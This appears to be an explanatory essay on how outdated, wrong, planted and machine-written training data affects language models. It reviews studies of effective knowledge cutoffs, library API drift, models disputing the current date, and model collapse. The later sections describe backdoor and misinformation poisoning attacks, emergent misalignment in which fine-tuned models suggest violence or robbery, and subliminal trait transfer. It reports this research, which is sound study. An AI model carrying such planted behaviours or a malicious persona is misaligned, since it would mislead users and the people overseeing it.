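Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the *effective cutoff* of a source, meaning the date of the version that a model's knowledge matches best. They tested how well models predict different versions of the same page, using a standard measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*, given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10.

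The researchers took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They defined a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions had the lowest average perplexity. For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, this was March 2020, the same month the Pile's compilers copied Wikipedia. Another model, RedPajama, had an effective cutoff in 2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023.

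Most of RedPajama's training text came from web crawls, which save whatever is online at the time, including old copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. Software meant to remove duplicates missed many copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data was from before 2023. Suppose a page about a toll bridge gave the toll as £10 until 2022 and £12 afterwards. If the training data has eight copies with the old toll and one with the new, the model will probably answer £10 when asked for the toll.

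The Pile's compilers had avoided this by including their copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained without these repeats no longer matched March 2020 sharply, and its effective cutoff was earlier.

Cheng and colleagues could check the cause only for models with public training data, all of them now old. A model that predicts an old version of a page well also doesn't necessarily repeat its outdated facts, since a page's style changes too. But the same mechanism should affect any model trained on large web crawls, unless its developers give recent versions more weight. It matters less for news articles, which people rarely rewrite. Their effective cutoff matched the end of the crawl.

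### A plan built on a removed function

Programmers rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. The maintainers sometimes mark a function as *deprecated*, meaning they intend to remove it. Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, used to have a function called execute(), which prepared a quantum circuit for a particular machine and ran it. Version 2.0, released in March 2025, does not include it.

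Suppose an agent that learned mostly from older code has to run 20 quantum experiments on a computer with Qiskit 2.0. It makes this plan:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Build the circuits | Works |
| 2. Import execute() | Fails as soon as the program starts |
| 3. Write a helper that runs any circuit through execute() | Needs rewriting |
| 4. Run all 20 experiments through the helper | Works once the helper does |
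| 5. Read and plot the results | May need rewriting, because newer functions can return results in a different form |

If the agent runs the program after step 2, it gets an error message within seconds and has lost one line of work. If it writes all five steps first, it has to work out which of them depended on the missing function. The error can also come much later, because Python doesn't check that a function exists until it reaches the line that calls it. A call to qiskit.execute() in a rarely used part of the program could fail weeks after the agent reported success.

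In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) asked 17 models to solve 50 tasks for three named versions of Qiskit. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 72% of the time for version 0.43, 43% for version 1.3 and 85% for version 2.0. Tasks that involved running circuits were the hardest, with average success rates across the models of 32%, 1% and 19% for the three versions, respectively.

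The results for the middle version look worse than they are, because code that ran but triggered a deprecation warning counted as a failure. Such warnings made up 284 of Opus 4.7's 485 failures across all its test runs. Weaker models mostly failed at the import, as in the table. A deprecation warning is useful to an agent because the old function still works, which leaves time to replace it. If the agent ignores the warning, its plan will break at a later upgrade.

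Error messages help models write code for the right library version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 problems that each required a particular version of a Python library. The best models solved about half at the first attempt, although most of the versions were old enough to be in their training data. When models could try again after seeing the error from a failed test, success typically rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. It rose more on the test the models had seen than on the hidden ones, so some of the repairs were probably too narrow.

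### When nothing fails

Some software changes produce no error. After one Python upgrade, for example, a program that used to print an order's priority as "Priority.HIGH" may print "3". If a haulage firm's program searches its orders for "Priority.HIGH", it will find none and finish normally. The urgent parcels stay in the depot, and the agent that wrote the program has no reason to revisit its plan.

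Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied 60 documented changes in Python and two other systems. For each task, they built a set of possible repairs and checked how many of the wrong ones would pass a test on typical inputs. When the change caused no error, 57% of the wrong repairs passed, compared with 30% when it did. Adding one test input based on the release notes, the maintainers' list of changes, lowered these figures to 8% and 5%.

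Those figures cover every repair on the menu, and models choose better than chance. On typical inputs, GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, chose a wrong repair that passed the test in 22 of 456 attempts. When it wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu, few of its wrong programs ran without errors, but 48% of those passed even with the extra input. A stronger model's remaining mistakes may be the hardest to catch.

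A program can work correctly and still be unsafe. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined which library versions ten models specified in their code. In 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, the code specified a version with a publicly known security flaw. Tests of what the program does usually don't reveal these flaws, so someone has to check the version numbers against a current list.

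Users often don't know to check whether a model's information is current. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who asked for code using the "latest" version of a library and got no warning that the model's training data might not cover it. One of them eventually realized the version was outdated and gave the model a link to the official documentation.

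### Old knowledge against new documents

When a document in the context window contradicts what a model learned in training, the model usually follows the document in simple cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied document at least 94% of the time, even on facts they had learned well. Models follow a document less often when its contradicting claim is implausible.

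Models can also be too easily swayed by irrelevant text. The same paper describes experiments in which researchers put an irrelevant passage before a question that a model could otherwise answer. In more than 60% of cases, the model no longer gave the answer it had learned.

No single part of the network seems to determine whether a model relies on the supplied text or its memory. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), earlier work identified attention heads that favour the text and others that favour memory, but a slight change in how much the two conflict can make the heads switch roles. *Task Matters* (2025) found that such conflicts do little harm when a task requires hardly any stored knowledge, but substantial harm when it requires a lot.

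*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 real changes to Python libraries, asking for code that used each changed or new function. The models' training data ended before December 2023, and most of the changes came later.

| What the prompt contained | Answers that took up the change | Of those, code that ran | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the change | 75% | 43% | about 32% |
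| The description and full documentation | 93% | 66% | about 62% |

Small changes to a familiar function, such as a renamed parameter, caused more trouble than new functions. This makes sense if old habits are the problem, because a model has none for a new function. When models had full documentation, 58% of their code for modified functions ran. Answering a question from a document may only require copying once, but a program contains dozens of small choices, and the model can fall back on the old pattern in any of them. Current models would probably score higher, since those tested were small or dated from 2023 and 2024.

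### Models that dispute the date

Some models have rejected the current date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18 reports that the model kept insisting it was 2024, the last year in its pretraining data. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model accused Karpathy of trickery when he offered evidence, and accepted the date only once it had access to live information.

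A model that has the date wrong can misread a whole task. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model, when asked to edit a factual newsletter about recent events, treated the text in its written reasoning as fiction set in 2025. In *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a user asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far. In its reasoning, the model considered a faulty clock and a test as explanations, then decided that the user wanted a forecast written as current news. It had already run a search, but for scheduled events, and search does little to correct a model that is looking for predictions.

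A model can also get the date right and still mistake past events for future ones. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a post on Google's developer forum, the model correctly gave the date as 3 April 2025, but then said that the January 2025 fires in California were in the future and that a document had wrongly put them in the past. These are anecdotes about one family of models, so they don't show how common the problem is.

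### What the remedies achieve

Looking things up has the best evidence behind it. In Misra and colleagues' tests, retrieving documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5%. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of 10 to 20 points when the prompt described the function the code needed.

An agent looks something up only if it suspects that its knowledge is incomplete. Cipollone and colleagues found that models often fell back on familiar functions that still exist, so the program may run and the agent has no reason to search. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. A scaffold could get around this by making the agent always check the installed version before it writes any code.

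Training on newer text also helps, though it is hard to say by how much. In Rasyidi and Faiz's results, eight models had training data that reached at least the month of Qiskit 2.0's release, and three had data that stopped well before it. The newer group averaged 63% on version 2.0 and the older group 16%. Much of this gap is because the newer models are better in general, since they also led by 58% to 29% on the oldest version, which both groups could have learned. The lead grew from about 30 points on the oldest version to 47 on version 2.0, so roughly 17 points might come from having seen the new version. This is a crude estimate from 11 models, and it applies to complete training runs, whereas continuing to train an existing model adds the risk that it forgets what it learned earlier.

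*Model editing* changes a network's parameters to replace one fact without retraining the whole model. It can only fix errors that the old fact causes. Ashik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time, so a perfect edit could have corrected at most that share. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes an editing method that promotes one predefined replacement for each old function. This suits a function that has only been renamed better than it suits execute(), whose replacement depends on what the program needs and may change how the program reads its results.

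Telling the model the date is the easiest remedy and the least reliable. In *Time craziness from the past*, another thread on Google's forum, one developer found that Gemini handled relative dates properly once the standing instructions included the current date. Another reported that the model ignored the same kind of instruction. Nobody in the thread measured a success rate. Cipollone and colleagues measured the equivalent for software and found that naming the required version brought no gain. A date or version number helps only if the model has learned which facts go with it, and training on a mixture of old and new text teaches this poorly.

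### Knowing about a change and adapting to it

An agent may fail because it doesn't know that something has changed, or because it knows and doesn't adjust the rest of its plan. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) mostly concerns the first problem. Agents had to repair programs after a library upgrade without being told what had changed. One model, qwen3-coder, failed in 151 of 300 runs and never compared the old and new versions of the library, which would have shown it the difference.

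Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, found many examples of the second problem. They gave agents 203 real upgrades to carry out, and the best system, which used GPT-5.5, completed 100. Across all systems, the most common fault was an incomplete change, where the agent started the right upgrade but missed some of the code it affected. This occurred in 36.5% of failures. In 31.5%, the new code ran but did the wrong thing. These categories overlap, and the AI models that assigned them agreed only moderately.

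In one case, a library had switched its identification numbers to a larger number format. Two agents evidently had information about the change, since they used the new format where the program contacted the library, but they left in place a helper function that converted the numbers back to the old format. Similarly, the agent with the quantum experiments might replace execute() but still read the results in the old form. The agents that kept betting the same way after bad football results had a comparable problem, since they had the information and didn't act on it.

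Putting the new fact in the prompt can often show which of the two problems an agent has. If the agent then succeeds, it was missing the fact. If it mentions the fact but keeps the old steps, more documentation probably won't help much, and the agent needs a reason to revisit its plan. Luo and colleagues wrote a short procedure that told agents to read the migration guide, update every affected part of the program and test the result. It raised the best system's total from 100 successful upgrades to about 115, but the system still failed on more than 40% of all the upgrades it attempted.

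## What wrong, planted and machine-written data does

Some claims in training text were never true, and the harm they do depends largely on whether they agree with each other. If a thousand people misremember a delivery address in different ways, the right address is still the most common one in the data, but if they all copied it from the same faulty list, a model will learn the wrong address. Statisticians call the first kind of error random and the second kind systematic, which includes the old bridge toll repeated in eight copies of a web page.

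### A chess model better than its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in chess games from Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the moves and the result of each game, but no board, rules or ratings. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than the players they learned to imitate.

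The gain came from the way the software picked moves. A setting called *temperature*, τ, controls how closely the choice follows the model's probabilities. If the model gives move *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the software picks it with probability

*p*ᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players did. Near zero, it always plays the most common move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players. Suppose that in one position 40% of players choose the good move and 60% choose bad moves. The table shows how often the model plays the good move.

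| Temperature | Players make six different mistakes (10% each) | Players all make the same mistake (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A model trained on many players' moves in effect takes a vote among them. The good move wins that vote even when most players missed it, as long as their mistakes differ, but if the players share a mistake, voting makes the model worse than they are.

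Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its teachers, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature almost to zero raised one model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonably but occasionally blunder in different ways.

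The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is much like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. The players in this larger group also varied less in their moves in common positions. Voting removes random mistakes, and the researchers say their results are not evidence that a model can find ideas that the people it learned from couldn't. If most haulage managers underestimate the risk of skipping a service, a model that learns only from their decisions will underestimate it too, at any sampling temperature.

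Scattered errors still have a cost, even when they leave the most common answer unchanged. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

*C*ε*ᵃ*,

where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. A standard argument predicts that *a* is 2, so that a tenth of the junk does a hundredth of the harm. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to data in which rare examples carry much of the information. The exponent also rose with model size, so in larger models the harm grew more steeply with the share of junk.

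### A few hundred planted documents

*Data poisoning* means deliberately planting text in training data to change what a model does. An attacker can make every planted document push the model in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

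Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. In this study, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

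A hundred planted documents were too few to work reliably in any model, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was not protected by being trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

One likely reason is that clean text doesn't contradict a backdoor. Pages that give the correct toll for a bridge can counteract a false one, but if a phrase appears only in the planted documents, no other text shows what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the planted documents being a smaller share of the data. In fine-tuning too, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

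Writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than making a subtly bad decision. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing flawed code, which earlier work found harder to plant. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the ten trillion that LeCun cited in 2024. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

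Some evidence from smaller models suggests that later training weakens a planted preference. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. After pretraining, the preference was about equally strong in models of different sizes. After ordinary instruction training, which contained no planted text, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This is encouraging, but even 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and a slight preference could still decide a close choice when an agent picks a supplier.

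False facts can do harm without any trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced part of the Pile with medical misinformation. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. When they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of these fields, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false text didn't cover.

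The researchers then replaced only 0.001% of the training data, and TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a clean model, which also makes mistakes. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a more informative result from the paper, which found that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%.

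The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not have noticed the problem. An agent planning a patient's treatment could then reason correctly from a false belief about a drug and produce a harmful plan. Changing the prompts and giving the models further instruction training didn't fix the problem. A program that checked the models' claims against a database of established medical relationships worked better, catching 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that catch rate with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one alarm in five was false.

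### Models that learn from models

Language models write a growing share of the web, so later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. This can gradually remove variety from the data, even if every page looks reasonable.

A bell curve shows how. Suppose a haulage firm records 100 delivery times, fits a bell curve to them and throws the records away. It then draws 100 new times from the curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats. The variance, which measures how spread out the times are, comes out slightly too small on average, because each fit measures the spread around the sample's own mean instead of the true one. With samples of size *n* and an original variance of σ², the average variance after *g* rounds is

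σ²(1 − 1/*n*)ᵍ.

Now suppose the firm keeps the real records and all the later samples, and fits each new curve to all of them. In round *k*, the variance shrinks on average by a fraction 1/(*nk*²). These losses get smaller so quickly that, with *n* = 100, their total never reaches 2%.

| Rounds | Variance left if only the latest sample is used | Variance left if all data is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
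| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Rare events disappear first. In the original curve, about one delivery in 740 arrives at least three standard deviations later than average. In a curve with 37% of the variance, a delay that long happens about once in three million deliveries, so a plan based on the narrower curve would leave no slack for it.

Researchers call this loss *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in Nature in 2024. They found that models trained on recursively generated data gradually lose information about the real distribution, according to the summary in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that the danger comes from replacing real data with synthetic data. When synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data, collapse did not occur in language models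 or image generators.

By 2026, the main disagreement was about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, and that keeping real data reduces it. But it also says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough ratio of real data. The proportion of real text may shrink even if nobody deletes any, a situation that *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates.

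The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word for errors that grow without limit, while the review uses it for any decline in performance as synthetic data builds up. Both sides can be right, as with the firm that keeps all its records, whose curve gets slightly worse but soon levels off. The evidence supports worrying about lost variety, especially in rare cases, more than it supports predictions that AI will ruin itself.

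How a model generates the data also matters. The experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* sampled with some randomness, and the paper does not establish what happens without it. A chess model at near-zero temperature discards unusual good moves along with blunders, so a successor trained only on its games would see less variety from the start. Selecting among the outputs can help. If a proof checker rejects the invalid proofs, the remaining ones contain information that did not come from the model, which is why reinforcement learning can use a model's own attempts.

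### Bad advice about cars, bad advice about everything

Systematic errors in one subject can also change how a model answers questions about others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming; for example, it suggested violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

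*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect in that study was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the request presented it as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the reason for writing it seemed to matter.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, careers, money, cars and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked how to make money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice gave ideas that included robbing a bank. Training on correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because models trained on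 obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the researchers didn't count as misaligned.

Rates in other models vary widely:

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Wrong advice on cars, careers or education | Over 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | Risky financial advice, plus chat data | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B | Five other combinations of model and bad advice, plus chat data | Negligible |

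The OLMo figure comes from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which found that the model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before this training. The others come from *Activation Oracles* (2025), which concludes that the added chat data suppressed the effect. The two papers used different tests, so the table doesn't rank the models, but it does suggest that mixing plenty of ordinary conversation into a faulty data set lowers the risk.

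### Why bad advice spreads

The best-supported explanation is that pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of character, and narrow bad data makes a malicious one more prominent. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture. Suppose that 98% of the advisers in the training text are honest and give harmful advice 1% of the time, while 2% are malicious and give it 90% of the time. After one piece of harmful advice, the probability that the adviser is malicious is

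(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65%,

and after two it is 99%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but thousands of harmful answers push the network in a similar way. The picture also fits the educational comparison, because an honest teacher would write insecure code too if a student asked for an example.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o by comparing its features before and after the training. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. They also made OpenAI's o3-mini misaligned by rewarding wrong answers, and it sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. The reward was a number and contained no description of a villain, so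 the model probably already had some representation of one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. When they strengthened single features, models that had been well behaved gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fiction may therefore influence how far the effects of bad training data spread, much as stories about AI systems influenced the models that Tice and colleagues trained.

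Similarity between subjects may also affect how misbehavior spreads. The retrained OLMo model misbehaved most on questions about safety and harm, the subjects closest to its training data, and less on questions about everyday advice and its view of the world. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the model represents the subjects as similar from the start, so that the spread is surprising only to people.

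### How solid the finding is

Later work has confirmed the effect but questioned how researchers measure it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies use a few dozen questions at most, and that the reported rate of misalignment depends on which AI model grades the answers and on the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. A model can also look misaligned when fine-tuning has only made it less competent.

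Their own test has 3,202 items and covers eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They ran it on eight open models fine-tuned on 13 harmful data sets, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. These comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning itself can explain the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. A company therefore couldn't learn from a single rate whether its agent is more likely to deceive customers or to give them dangerous advice. The researchers trained each model only once on each data set, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

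How easily the damage can be undone is less certain. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that models recovered almost at once, but attributes this largely to a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They consider the phenomenon more brittle than earlier work implied. A quick recovery might show only that a model has picked up a superficial cue, so developers should test it on prompts of several styles before relying on the repair. The tests in these studies mostly score single answers, so it remains unclear how such a model would act as an agent over a long task.

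### A liking for wolves in a list of numbers

Anyone who reads the data can see insecure code or bad advice, but in *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the lists. The student's training data doesn't include the instruction about cats, but the student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The original study found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues also found it in Gemma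 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

One explanation is that a network can't raise the probability of one token without also raising the probability of some unrelated tokens. A teacher that favours cats would then slightly favour certain numbers, and a student that learns to favour those numbers would drift towards cats. Other researchers found that the effect depends on the few positions where teacher and student would have chosen different digits, and that it vanishes when training excludes them. The bias in each list is tiny, but it always points the same way, so it doesn't average out over thousands of lists.

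Nief and colleagues show that the effect is fragile. The open-model experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it freezes the network and trains a small add-on. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. Transfer also depended on the standing instructions that tell the model who it is. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B students mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, for one size of add-on. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

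| Instructions during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no instructions | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The effects are large only when training and testing use the same named identity. When the researchers switched on the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the instructions, they recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. The student had apparently learned to associate the preference with the name.

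This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but also makes the trait easy to miss, since a tester who changes the instructions may see nothing unusual. Filtering the data for suspicious content wouldn't help, because the lists contain only numbers. The experiments with open models concern favourite animals, trees and bands, so they don't show that a habit of planning badly or deceiving people would spread in the same way. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether LoRA explains the original results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.
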